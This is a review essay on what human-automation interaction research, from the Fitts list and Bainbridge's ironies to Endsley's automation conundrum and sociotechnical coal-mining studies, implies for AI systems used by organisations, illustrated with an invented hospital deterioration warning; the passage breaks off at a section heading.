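# What research on people working with automation can tell the designers of AI systems for organisations

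## The research tradition, and how AI systems differ from classical automation

Human-automation interaction is the study of how people use, monitor and take over from machines that do part of their work. It belongs to human factors, the discipline that tries to fit equipment to the people who operate it, and it developed around pilots, air traffic controllers and power-station operators. Over about seventy years, its researchers have built theories, run simulator experiments, watched systems in daily use and investigated accidents. Much of that work deals with jobs in which a machine does the routine part and a person watches it and steps in when something goes wrong.

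Hospitals, companies, public agencies and armed forces now ask their staff to do the same with systems that learned their behaviour from data. How far the older findings apply depends on how these systems resemble an autopilot and how they differ from it. This section defines its terms first because researchers use some of them inconsistently.

### Terms

Classical automation, such as a smoke detector or an autopilot that holds a heading, carries out part of a task by following rules its engineers wrote. An AI system gets its behaviour mainly from machine learning, which adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Spam filters work this way, and so do chatbots that run on a language model, which learned how to continue a text from a large amount of text.

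As a working definition, autonomy is a system's capacity to choose its own actions towards a goal in conditions that nobody fully specified beforehand. A delivery robot that finds its own way round a blocked pavement has some autonomy. Authors disagree about the definition. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, reserve the word for technology that learns, copes with situations its designers did not foresee and has some authority to direct itself. They therefore exclude adaptive automation, such as a cockpit aid that takes over a chore when sensors detect a high workload, because the designer fixed the trigger in advance. Yet they also quote with approval a definition of autonomy as the ability to do a human teammate's share of the task and of the teamwork. A warehouse cart that they describe as potentially highly autonomous would not meet that definition, because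 it plans its own work and has no social relationship with anyone. Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, add that "autonomy" can refer to the worker's freedom, to the machine's, or to the relationship between them.

Human-autonomy teaming is work in which people and an autonomous agent have interdependent roles and a shared goal. The term also refers to the study of such work. The standard military example is a pilot who flies a mission with an uncrewed aircraft as wingman. A sociotechnical system is the wider combination of people, roles, rules and technology that together produce an outcome, so designers cannot design any one part well without considering the others. In a pharmacy, for instance, whether patients get the right drug depends on the dispensing robot, the pharmacist, the prescription rules and the queue at the counter.

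The other terms concern how the work divides between person and machine, and how that division can fail.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of automation | How much of a task the machine does, counting both how late a stage it reaches (from gathering information to acting) and how much it does within each stage | Software that displays traffic has a low degree; software that also picks the route has a higher one; a car that drives the route has a higher one still |
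| Situation awareness | Knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next | A controller sees two aircraft converge, realises that they are at the same height and expects a conflict within two minutes |
| Out-of-the-loop problem | The difficulty of noticing a fault and taking over after a period in which the machine did the work | After twenty minutes of assisted driving, a driver looks up and must steer round roadworks at once |
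| Complacency | Checking a machine less than its actual reliability warrants | An accountant stops spot-checking software that misreads one invoice in fifty |
| Automation bias | Following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it | A radiologist passes over a fracture that the software left unmarked |
| Trust calibration | The match between how far a person trusts a system and how well it performs | A forecaster relies on a model for rain, which it predicts well, and overrides it for fog, which it predicts badly |
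| Oversight | Watching an AI system's work with the knowledge, time and authority to correct or stop it | A benefits officer understands the file, has time to read it and may reverse the system's decision |
| Drift | A change in a system's performance over time, because someone updated the model or because its inputs or surroundings changed | A fraud detector misses more cases as criminals change their methods |

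### From function lists to learned systems

Human factors took shape during the Second World War, and its early researchers worked mostly on displays and controls, studying what people could see, hear and reach. *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system* (Fitts, 1951), a report that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited for the US Air Navigation Development Board, became the founding text on function allocation, the question of which jobs to give to people and which to machines. It contains a list of eleven statements, which *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints in full. According to the list, humans appeared better than the machines of the day at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information and recalling the relevant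 part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines appeared better at responding quickly and forcefully, doing repetitive routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once.

Fitts and his co-authors qualified their list, which, taken literally, would have engineers automate whatever a machine does better and leave the rest to the operator. They added that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future", doubted that people could reliably monitor a complex machine and take over when it broke down, and expected pilots who relied on the autopilot to lose some manual skill. Fitts himself later called the list-making "trivial and somewhat misleading". Other critics objected to the idea of substituting a machine for a person, because a computer that takes over a task changes the remaining work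 and creates new human strengths and weaknesses. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a rough theory of what engineers actually automate, and they cite a 1997 review that found it was still the most widely used method for allocating tasks. The list is most dated where it assigns induction, pattern perception and judgement to people, since machine learning is a form of induction.

By the 1970s computers could run a process by themselves for a while, which changed the operator's job. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely operated underwater vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms. Their taxonomy of ten levels of automation became a reference point for the field. The operator of such a vehicle might tell the arm to take a nut off a bolt and then watch. In this arrangement, called supervisory control, a person sets the starting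 conditions, monitors and occasionally adjusts, while a computer handles the moment-to-moment control through its own sensors and motors. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the work a machine can do into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The degree of automation depends on how much the machine does at each stage.

*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) reports on a workshop of nine experts. They thought their field knew how to design displays and manual controls, but called themselves "neophytes" at designing for a person who oversees a computer. They also disagreed about how to study this kind of work. Researchers could observe real plants, where they could not control the conditions; build large simulators, which were very expensive; or run small laboratory tasks, which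 might leave out conditions that matter.

Research in the 1980s and 1990s studied problems from cockpits and control rooms. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation can leave the operator with the harder parts of the job. In the following decade Sarter and Woods described mode confusion, in which the operator is wrong about which state the machine is in or what it will do in that state. *History and future of human-automation interaction*, by Janssen, Donker and colleagues, gives the example of cruise control. Adaptive cruise control slows down behind a slower vehicle and ordinary cruise control does not, so a driver who mistakes one for the other may crash even though nothing has broken. The paper also describes Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 distinction between misuse of automation (relying on it too much), disuse (relying on it too little) and abuse (installing it without thinking through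 the consequences). It surveys fifty years of a single journal, so its history is partial, but it shows a change in who the users are. Early work concerned domain-specific systems and, later, professionals in safety-critical jobs. More recent work includes people with little or no training on the system they are using.

After 2000 some researchers stopped asking who does what and began asking how to make machines into "team players". Lyons and colleagues illustrate the shift with a pilot who sets an autopilot the way one picks a floor in a lift, but who would recoil if a drone replaced a trusted wingman. The pilot can easily verify what the autopilot does, but has to wonder whether the drone understands the threat and will help when needed. Berretta and colleagues summarise how O'Neill and co-authors define human-autonomy teaming: it requires a machine with high agency, communication, information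 about the machine's intent, an evolving shared picture of the task, and interdependence. The US National Academies have since drawn up research objectives for such teams.

Research on systems that learn has added to these approaches without replacing them. In *New paradigmatic orientations and research agenda of human factors science*, Xu, Gao and Ge (2022) trace the field's frameworks from the machine age onwards and find that the old method of comparing human and machine abilities is still useful alongside the idea of human-machine teaming. They also return to the sociotechnical tradition, which began with a study of coal mining, and argue that systems that learn make the boundary of an organisation's work system less fixed.

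### One hospital warning in three versions

An invented example illustrates the differences. On a hospital ward, an infection or a bleed can turn a stable patient into an emergency over a few hours. The hospital wants a warning early enough to act on, and it could get one in three ways.

The threshold alarm is classical automation. It follows a rule that doctors and engineers wrote and that a nurse can recite: the monitor alerts a nurse if the patient takes 25 or more breaths a minute, the upper blood-pressure reading falls to 90 or below, or the pulse passes 130.

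The risk score is an AI system. Its developers took the records of many thousands of earlier patients, marked those who died or went to intensive care within the next 24 hours, and trained a model to tell these patients from the rest. Every hour the model turns a current patient's measurements, age and laboratory results into a number between 0 and 1, and the nurse gets an alert when the number exceeds a cut-off that the hospital chose.

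The agent is also an AI system, but it has more autonomy. It is a language model with software that lets it search the patient's record, read the results and take further steps. It goes through the notes, test results and drug chart, writes a paragraph on why the patient may be getting worse, and proposes orders such as blood cultures or intravenous fluids. A doctor decides whether to sign the orders.

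### Differences of kind and of degree

Researchers disagree about whether AI systems are fundamentally different from earlier automation. Xu, Dainoff and colleagues (2021) describe both positions in *From Human-Computer Interaction to Human-AI Interaction*. Kaber argued in 2018 that Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation never described agents that formulate their own objectives. O'Neill and co-authors nonetheless used those levels in 2020 to place automation and autonomy on one continuum. Xu and colleagues agree with Kaber and consider human-like abilities, such as learning and reasoning, the essential difference.

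The ward example suggests that this dispute mixes the question of how much a machine does with the question of where its behaviour comes from. The threshold alarm and the risk score have nearly the same degree of automation, since each turns measurements into an alert and leaves the rest to the nurse. Neither has much autonomy. But their behaviour comes from different sources, and a scale of how much the machine does can't measure that difference.

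Systems whose behaviour comes from training differ in kind from those that follow a written rule. Anyone can compare the threshold alarm with its rule, and a mismatch is a fault. Nobody wrote a rule for how the risk score should weigh a falling blood pressure against a patient's age. The developers chose the data, the outcome to predict and the training procedure, and training set the weights. When the score misses a patient, staff have no rule to check it against, so they can only count how often it misses. The choice of outcome also brings the hospital's past habits into the model. Whether an earlier patient went to intensive care depended partly on whether a bed was free, and the model may have learned that pattern along with the medical ones.

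Unpredictability is a less reliable dividing line. Xu and colleagues list non-deterministic results as a mark of AI-based systems, while Lyons and colleagues call all machines deterministic and say the line between automation and autonomy depends on the observer's perception. Neither claim fits all three warnings. A risk score with fixed weights gives the same number for the same inputs. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the agent may propose different orders when it reads the same record twice.

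Users of classical automation also had trouble seeing the reasons for what it did. The driver who had the wrong cruise control in mind could not see what the car was about to do, and Janssen and colleagues describe power stations where the same alarm can mean a real fault or ordinary repair work, depending on the state of the plant. AI systems differ from classical automation in degree for users, but the difference is closer to one of kind for the people who build and maintain them. An engineer with the documentation can trace why a classical system acted, while the developers of a large learned model often cannot trace why it did. The agent will give reasons if a doctor asks, but those reasons are further output from the same model and are not guaranteed to match the computation behind the order. They may well sway the doctor anyway. In an experiment that Lyons and colleagues cite, compliance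 with a route planner for drones doubled once participants could see why it proposed a change of route.

Classical automation also has limits that it doesn't signal, but they tend to be easier to predict than those of an AI system. Some heart drugs hold the pulse down, so a patient who takes them can deteriorate without reaching the alarm's threshold of 130. A doctor who knows the rule and the drug can work this out in advance. If the developers of the risk score had almost no pregnant patients in their data, the model would still produce a score for a pregnant patient, and that score would look like any other.

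Fluent, plausible errors come mainly from the agent. If the threshold alarm goes off because a sensor has slipped, the nurse looks at the patient and sees the mistake. The agent might write that kidney function has worsened since Tuesday and propose stopping a drug for that reason, when the Tuesday result came from a different test. Classical instruments can mislead too, since a stuck gauge shows a believable reading, but they don't give an argument for it. This is a difference in kind, and it separates language models from the risk score as well as from classical automation. The agent's writing style may add to the problem. Lyons and colleagues distinguish how human a machine seems from how autonomous it is, and give the example of Paro, a robotic baby seal that may draw strong social responses with no autonomy at all. By the same reasoning, people could give an agent that writes like a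 colleague as much credit as a colleague, even if it contributed no more than the risk score.

Machinery has always been subject to drift, and Fitts and his co-authors counted maintenance and calibration among the considerations in dividing work between people and machines. Even the threshold alarm, which has a fixed rule, will raise more false alarms if the ward starts to admit sicker patients. Learned systems have more ways to drift. A new laboratory method or a new form for nursing notes can shift the inputs of the risk score. If nurses act on its alerts and save patients, the records for the next round of training will show that those patients did not deteriorate. An update to the agent's language model is the hardest case to manage, because it can change behaviour across every task at once and the supplier cannot give a complete list of what changed. Most of these differences from classical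 automation are of degree, but the supplier's inability to list every change follows from the model's lack of an explicit rule.

Breadth is also, at first, a difference of degree. Lyons and colleagues define automation by its narrow, well-defined task, though a modern flight computer already performs many tasks. Its engineers, however, listed and tested them all. The agent that looks for deterioration can also draft a discharge letter or answer a question about a dose, and staff will find uses that nobody evaluated. A hospital that has tested the agent's warnings has learned little about its dosing advice. The agent also has no single degree of automation, because the degree depends on what the doctor asks for.

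Newer agents also take the initiative over long tasks. Autopilots also run for hours, but these agents choose many of the intermediate steps themselves, which is a difference in kind. Sheridan and Hennessy concluded that a supervisory control system can never be completely closed, because the human supervisor must be able to set subgoals. A doctor who asks an agent to watch a patient overnight hands over many of those subgoals, such as what to check, when to check it, which test to propose, and whether a result needs a second look. If the agent misreads a note at one in the morning, every later step may build on the mistake, and the order that reaches the doctor at six can look sensible if the doctor reviews nothing else.

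## Theories of the person who monitors a machine

The doctor who signs the agent's orders at six in the morning is monitoring a machine, a job psychologists were analysing decades before language models existed. Several theories explain why people often do this job badly. Each describes a mechanism, so experiments or accident records could disprove it.

### The work that automation leaves over

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants such as power stations, with some examples from cockpits. It begins with a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates as much as possible, but still leaves them every task that nobody could work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, most of them difficult, and the automation removes the practice and knowledge that operators need to do them.

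Manual skill fades without practice, so an experienced operator who has long watched an automatic controller may perform like a novice again. A practised operator moves a plant smoothly to a new output with few adjustments, while a novice overcorrects and makes the output swing above and below the target. If the temperature swings after an out-of-practice operator takes over, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he turned the valve too far. People usually take over because something has already gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

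Knowledge of how the process works also fades, and Bainbridge thought people acquire it only by using it and seeing the results. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on staff who had learned by controlling them manually, and that later staff would not have this experience. The equivalent on a ward would be doctors who have always read the agent's summary and seldom worked out from a chart that a patient was bleeding.

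Operators also need to know what is happening now. Someone actively controlling a process has predictions and plans for its next few minutes, and these take time to form. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the plant. An operator who must immediately take over from an automatic controller has no time to prepare in this way.

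If she was right, people who have only monitored a task should take over less well than people who have been doing it. The gap should grow with the time since they last practised and shrink if they have more time to study the situation before acting. Her theory would be wrong if people who had been monitoring, with no practice and no warning, did as well as active operators. The five-page paper consists mostly of reasoning, supported by a few studies, so later researchers did much of the testing.

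Bainbridge thought monitoring a machine was harder than it looked, even without having to take over. She cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. An automatic alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge also called checking the computer's decisions "an impossible task". Designers install a computer because it decides faster or better than the operator, so the operator cannot verify its decisions as it makes them. He can only judge whether they look acceptable, using the same judgement that the designers thought inadequate.

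That argument depends partly on time pressure, and Bainbridge concluded that people without it can be impressive problem solvers. A doctor with twenty minutes could open the notes and check the agent's reasoning. But a proper check may take as long as the original work. She described a study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with computer assistance, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

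The remedies Lisanne Bainbridge proposed in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) included having operators control the plant manually for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impractical. She argued that trainers should teach general strategies, since nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She also wanted automation to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until operators can no longer control it. Plants that rarely need intervention, she suggested, may need the most training.

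Bainbridge argued that if operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods they can follow, even if those methods are less efficient. This remedy is harder to apply to machine learning. The developers of the risk score could choose a simple model with a few inputs and accept some loss of accuracy, but the agent's developers have much less choice because they don't specify how a language model reaches its answer.

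### How much to hand over

Designers also need a way to describe how much of a job they give to the machine. Sheridan and Verplank's scale has ten levels, from a person who does everything to a computer that acts on its own and decides whether to tell anyone. At the levels in between, the computer may suggest an action, carry it out if the person approves, carry it out unless the person objects in time, or act first and report afterwards. The scale mainly describes who chooses the action and barely covers who gathers the information for that choice.

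*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) dealt with this by letting the level of automation differ between its four stages of work. The three hospital warnings fit the stages as follows.

| Stage | Threshold alarm | Risk score | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire information | Takes breathing rate, blood pressure and pulse from sensors | Collects measurements, age and laboratory results every hour | Searches the notes, results and drug chart, and selects what to read |
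| Analyse it | Compares each reading with a fixed limit | Combines everything into one number | Writes an explanation of why the patient may be getting worse |
| Select an action | Leaves this to the nurse | Leaves this to the nurse | Proposes orders |
| Carry it out | Does nothing beyond the alert | Does nothing beyond the alert | Does nothing until a doctor signs |

The agent differs from the other two at the first stage as well as the third. A nurse who hears the alarm can look at the same three readings, whereas a doctor who reads the agent's paragraph sees only what the agent selected, which may not include the decisive note. The agent would sit near the middle of the ten-level scale, where the computer acts only with a person's approval, but the doctor may approve an order without the relevant facts.

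Parasuraman (2000), in *Designing automation for human use*, explained how designers could use the stages and levels to make choices. For each option, they should first consider its effects on workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill, and then the automation's reliability, the risks of its decisions and actions, and how easily it fits with other systems. The ward agent's designers would have to ask whether doctors could still recognise a deteriorating patient unaided after a year of using it. The procedure works only if the effects on users vary consistently with the stage and level, and experimenters disagree about whether they do.

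### Whether levels help designers

Kaber, an engineer who had long worked on levels of automation, reopened the argument about them in the lead paper of a journal's special issue. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* summarises some of the conceptual criticisms he discussed. Critics had argued that designers should avoid some levels, that the levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome, and that the framework addresses the wrong design question. Kaber still wanted to keep the framework and make it more detailed.

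Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, replied that more detail would not help. They wrote that human factors models had been of little use for predicting performance in their twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control. By their account, Kaber wanted to keep the levels because designers find them handy and researchers have nothing better to offer. They answered that a model that predicts poorly isn't handy for someone designing a safety-critical system, and that the lack of a replacement doesn't make a theory correct. Given 65 years of effort, they suspected that the concepts were faulty and that more data would not fix them.

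Jamieson and Skraaning also described how practitioners had fared with levels of automation. In 2003 the US aviation regulator, the FAA, included a list of levels, from high to low, in its design standard *Automation*. They report that ten years later an FAA working group found that several airlines had adopted rigid definitions of levels and then abandoned them. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately, and the combinations have no natural order from low to high. In 2014 a software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger asked a workshop on drilling automation whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

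These cases show that a single scale of automation levels describes some equipment badly. They are weaker evidence against the idea that a person's performance depends on how much the machine does, because neither the airlines nor the drilling engineers measured that relationship. Other practitioners have kept levels. The standards body SAE adopted a six-level scale for driving automation, although Jamieson and Skraaning point out that it excludes automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance.

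Defenders of the framework reply that it was meant to organise design choices, and that critics judge it as if it were meant to predict behaviour. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published level descriptions more seriously than expected. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) presents the taxonomy with a model of the trade-offs in raising the degree of automation. He argues that simpler and more elaborate versions of the model can address some of Kaber's concerns.

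The defence is convincing only for the taxonomy. The table of hospital warnings showed, without any prediction, that the doctor sees only what the agent selected. But Parasuraman and colleagues also called their model an "objective basis" for deciding what to automate and how far, and a designer who chooses between options by their effects on workload and skill has to predict those effects. If the predictions are unreliable in complex work, the stages can still serve as a checklist of what to examine, but a hospital can't use them to decide which option to buy.

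A checklist of stages also leaves out some design questions. When Jamieson and Skraaning helped develop operating concepts for highly automated nuclear plants, they had to ask whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or with one agent that represented them all. They also had to ask whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with the automation. A hospital with several AI systems on the same ward has to answer both questions. Some critics would therefore work out how people and machines depend on each other before deciding how much the machine should do.

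### When people rely on a machine

However well designers divide the work between people and a machine, the people still decide how much to rely on it. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) explained misuse (relying on automation too much) and disuse (relying on it too little) by the operator's trust, workload, perceived risk and confidence in their own ability. A busy operator tends to check a usually reliable machine too little. Frequent false alarms push people towards disuse. Careless installation, which Parasuraman and Riley called abuse, can cause both misuse and disuse.

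When a problem is rare, even a fairly good detector can produce mostly false alerts, which can lead to disuse. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 patients deteriorate on a given day, and that a risk score flags 90% of them and 5% of the others. It will produce 90 correct alerts and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of the alerts concern a patient in danger, and a nurse who answers every alert will usually find nothing wrong. If she starts to ignore them, some of the blame belongs to whoever chose the cut-off without working out how many alerts it would produce. If false alerts are the cause, a higher cut-off should make nurses respond more often, though it would also miss more patients. If their response didn't change after months with few false alerts, the disuse would need another explanation.

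Lee and See developed the theory of trust further in 2004. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, trust rests on information about the machine's performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose for which its designers built it. A nurse deciding whether to trust the risk score might consider how many deteriorating patients it has caught, which measurements it uses, and whether the hospital bought it to protect patients or to free beds.

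Trust affects how much people rely on a machine, but it is not the only influence. A doctor who distrusts the agent may still sign its orders if twelve patients are waiting. Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, lists time pressure, workload, competing tasks, the person's confidence in their own ability and how recently the machine failed among the factors that affect trust itself.

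Calibrated trust matches what the machine can do, so it is different from high trust. A supplier who shows that staff trust its product more than they did last year has not shown whether that trust is calibrated. Suppose a risk score is right 95% of the time on a surgical ward and 70% of the time on a maternity ward. A nurse who expects it to be right about 85% of the time on both would be roughly correct on average, but would trust it too little in surgery and too much in maternity. Lee and See asked whether a person's trust changes as the machine's capability changes, and whether it applies to a particular function and moment or to the machine as a whole. Endsley separates general confidence in a system from confidence in it in the present situation, which depends on whether the system is working, has good data and is operating in the conditions its engineers programmed it for.

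Lee and See's theory implies that better information about performance, process or purpose should increase reliance where the machine does well and reduce it where the machine does badly. Information that only made people accept more of the machine's output, whether right or wrong, would not improve calibration. The theory applies to AI systems without much change, but the information is harder to obtain. Developers often can't explain the process, a general-purpose agent has no single purpose, and a record of good performance may no longer apply after the supplier updates the model.

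### The automation conundrum

*From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) combines work on situation awareness, monitoring and trust into one model of how people oversee autonomous systems. People trust a reliable machine and turn their attention to other things. When a machine does more of the job, its supervisor also becomes more passive and takes in less of what they see. Both effects reduce situation awareness, so the supervisor notices faults later and takes longer to regain control. The design of the display and the division of work between person and machine can weaken these effects. Endsley's "automation conundrum" is the claim that as a system becomes more automated and more reliable, its operators become less likely to be able to take over when necessary.

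Her 2018 presentation includes figures from California's tests of self-driving cars, which show how rare interventions can become. In 2017, Mercedes-Benz's cars averaged 4.5 miles per disengagement, which is when the automation stops driving. Nissan's averaged 208 miles and Waymo's 5,596. Human drivers had one crash in about 490,000 miles. These figures don't measure relative safety, because a disengagement is much less serious than a crash and the companies may have tested on different roads. At these rates, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have to intervene every few minutes in the Mercedes-Benz but about twice a year in the Waymo, and the conundrum implies that they would be less ready to intervene in the Waymo.

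A more reliable machine can be safer even if its supervisor misses a larger share of its failures, because the number of uncorrected failures also depends on how often the machine fails. Suppose a machine fails in 10 of every 1,000 tasks and its supervisor misses 20% of the failures, which leaves 2 uncorrected. If engineers reduce the failures to 1 in 1,000, at most 1 can remain uncorrected, even if the supervisor now misses every failure. A smaller improvement could increase the number of uncorrected failures. If the machine still failed 8 times and the supervisor missed 40% of the failures, about 3 would remain. The severity of the failures matters too. Wickens has described a "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves routine performance but makes the outcome worse when the automation fails.

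An experimenter could test the conundrum by varying only the machine's reliability and keeping the display and the task the same. If people noticed failures and took over equally well at every level of reliability, Endsley's claim would be wrong. Observing systems in ordinary use is less decisive because, in her model, a good display can compensate for the loss of awareness, so almost any successful takeover could be credited to the display.

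### Which ironies of AI are new

*Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) argues that all of Bainbridge's problems remain when people supervise AI systems, and adds five more. Some of the five follow from the older theories, while others depend on a new premise about machine learning.

Her first irony is that AI is still not very intelligent. She argues that systems based on pattern recognition lack a model of cause and effect and cope badly with situations unlike their training data, so people will have to handle what the systems can't. Some of her evidence concerns ChatGPT in early 2023, and language models have improved greatly since then. Her conclusion about people still holds, because it rests on Bainbridge's argument about leftover tasks, which applies as long as any tasks are left over. With machine learning, however, designers know less about what will be left over. The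 designer of an automated plant could list the operations that stayed manual, such as starting up, but nobody can list in advance all the patients for whom the risk score will fail.

Endsley next claims that people understand a system less as it becomes more intelligent and adaptive. Users of classical automation already had trouble forming an accurate picture of how it worked, as mode confusion showed. The new premise is that a learned system has no explicit rules, so users must infer its behaviour from experience. Endsley adds that the system may keep changing as it learns, although a risk score with fixed weights does not. Her argument leads to the testable prediction that experienced users should become worse at anticipating a model's errors after its supplier updates it unannounced, because they would still be relying on what they learned about the old version.

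The irony that more capable AI makes people less able to compensate for its faults follows from the premises already given. People who know that they have lost track of a situation usually slow down and look for more information, but they are poor judges of when this has happened. Endsley cites her meta-analysis of 37 studies, which found very little correlation between people's measured situation awareness and their own assessment of it. She also cites a study of Tesla drivers by Nordhoff and colleagues, in which 46% believed that the autopilot improved their situation awareness while 45% reported more complacency. These self-reports show a tension in the drivers' beliefs but don't measure how well they drove. Endsley accepts that this problem exists with all automation, but she applies her conundrum to AI and expects the problem to be worse there because AI systems do more and are harder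 to understand.

Her irony about hidden limitations and biases combines a new premise with an old mechanism, in which people start from a machine's recommendation and then look for evidence that supports it. This undermines the usual reason for adding a human check. If a doctor and a risk score each miss 10% of deteriorating patients independently, together they miss only 1%. But if the doctor examines only the patients whom the score flags, together they miss at least 10%.

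The new premise is that the machine's errors may be concentrated among patients who were scarce in the training data, and that the developers may not know which patients these are. Endsley said in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes* that some biases are easy to see, such as when an image generator often draws a man when asked for a doctor, but that biases are harder to recognise in more advanced systems. A hospital could test part of this claim by comparing, for each group of patients, the errors of doctors who see the score with those of doctors who don't. If doctors corrected the score's errors as often for poorly represented groups as for others, the bias would be less of a threat than she fears.

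The last irony is that natural communication makes an AI system's trustworthiness harder to judge. People normally assess information by its source, its age and whether other data contradict it, and a fluent paragraph can leave all of this out. This concern applies to language models but not to the risk score, which contains no prose. Endsley supports it with a test by Brewster and colleagues, in which ChatGPT produced false narratives on 80 of 100 topics known for misinformation. The test did not measure whether the fluent style made these falsehoods harder for readers to detect. A direct test would give doctors the same correct and incorrect findings, either as the agent's paragraph or as a list with dates and sources, and compare how many errors they caught. If they caught more with the list, and adding dates and sources to the paragraph removed the difference, the missing cues would be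 the cause, and the agent could keep writing in ordinary language.

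## Theories that take the organisation as the unit of design

A ward can do worse with the agent than without it, even if the doctor properly checks every order the agent proposes. Suppose doctors used to order blood cultures for two patients each morning, and the agent proposes them for six, all for good medical reasons. Nurses must then draw six sets of blood in the busiest hour of the shift, the laboratory queue grows, and the sickest patient's result comes back later than before. An experiment on the doctor and the agent alone would show only correct decisions. Some researchers therefore design the work system as a whole, an idea that began in British coal mines.

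### What longwall mining did to work groups

Before mechanisation, small groups of miners dug coal by hand from short stretches of the seam, and each group handled the entire job. Longwall mining put a much larger workforce on one long face. It gave each man a single task and left supervisors to do the coordinating that the groups had done for themselves (Trist, 1981, *The evolution of socio-technical systems*). Eric Trist, a researcher at London's Tavistock Institute, and his colleague Ken Bamforth, a former miner, described the results in 1951. Men on different shifts depended on each other's work but seldom met. They blamed one another for what was left undone, and some coped with the strain by staying away from work.

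Mechanisation did not require this arrangement. In 1949 Bamforth returned to the South Yorkshire colliery where he used to work and found miners on a new seam swapping roles and shifts within largely self-governing groups. Trist recalled low absence, few accidents and high productivity there, with more machinery than the old hand-working groups had. Engineers normally designed the equipment, accepted whatever organisation it seemed to need, and tried to offset the harm to workers with better conditions. Trist proposed looking for the best match between the social and technical parts from the start, which sociotechnical researchers call joint optimisation.

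In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues tested the idea with a study first published in a 1963 book. They compared two longwall faces at neighbouring pits that had the same cutting technology and set of jobs. On one face, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each with its own task and pay. On the other, 41 men worked as a single team, rotated between jobs and shared their pay equally.

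| Measure | Fourteen separate groups | One shared team |
|---|---|---|
| Working time that went on anything other than the main tasks | 32% | Under 1% |
| Shifts that men missed | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Production cycles behind schedule when the coal-filling shift ended | 69% | 5% |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

Most of the wasted time on the first face went on work that one group had made for another. For instance, the men who shovelled coal left an average of 11% of it behind, and the next shift had to clear it before moving the conveyor. Nobody objected, because the pit paid for the extra work. Managers considered this face normal and well run because they had come to regard its output as natural. A hospital that judges its AI agent against last year's figures could make the same mistake.

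The comparison covered only one face of each kind, and the shared team had chosen its own members and was paid differently. Trist and colleagues claimed to have established only the direction of the result, not its size. They also compared two shared teams in the same pit, under the same pay agreement. The team whose members moved more freely between jobs extracted 2 to 3% more of the available coal. Pay can't explain that gap, but it is far smaller than the gap in the first comparison.

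Reorganising the coalface also affected the shared team's supervisors, who no longer had to bargain over every extra task. Some felt that their jobs had disappeared. Managers and the union took a year to agree the new arrangement. Allsop and Wray, in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, found that British miners' autonomy survived several new technologies and payment systems, but ended when full automation brought surveillance that let managers see how the work was done. An agent that logs how quickly each doctor on a ward approves its orders could similarly reduce the doctors' autonomy, even if the hospital introduced the log to improve oversight.

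### Cognitive work analysis

Besides the principle of joint optimisation, designers need a way to find out what a job involves. Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø laboratory, developed the ideas behind cognitive work analysis, and Kim Vicente set out the full method in a 1999 book. The analyst starts with what the work requires, whoever or whatever does it. For the ward, this means listing its purposes, the things it has to balance (such as nurses' time against the risk of waiting), the functions it must perform and the equipment for each. The analyst then examines the decisions people face, the strategies they could use, the ways of dividing the work, and the skills each division would require.

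Listing the strategies can reveal losses that a comparison of accuracy would miss. A nurse may notice that a patient is getting worse by checking his readings, seeing the colour of his skin, or hearing from his wife that he isn't himself. The agent has only what somebody has entered in the record. If nurses spend less time at the bedside because the agent monitors the charts, the ward loses the last two strategies, and the agent gets less detailed notes.

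Vicente wanted a method for designing systems that don't exist yet, when there is no current practice to observe. He therefore mapped the limits on what people can do in their work and let them choose how to work within those limits. This method suits a hospital planning its first AI agent. It is less help with the agent itself, because the developers can't list all the limits of what the agent can do.

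### Joint cognitive systems

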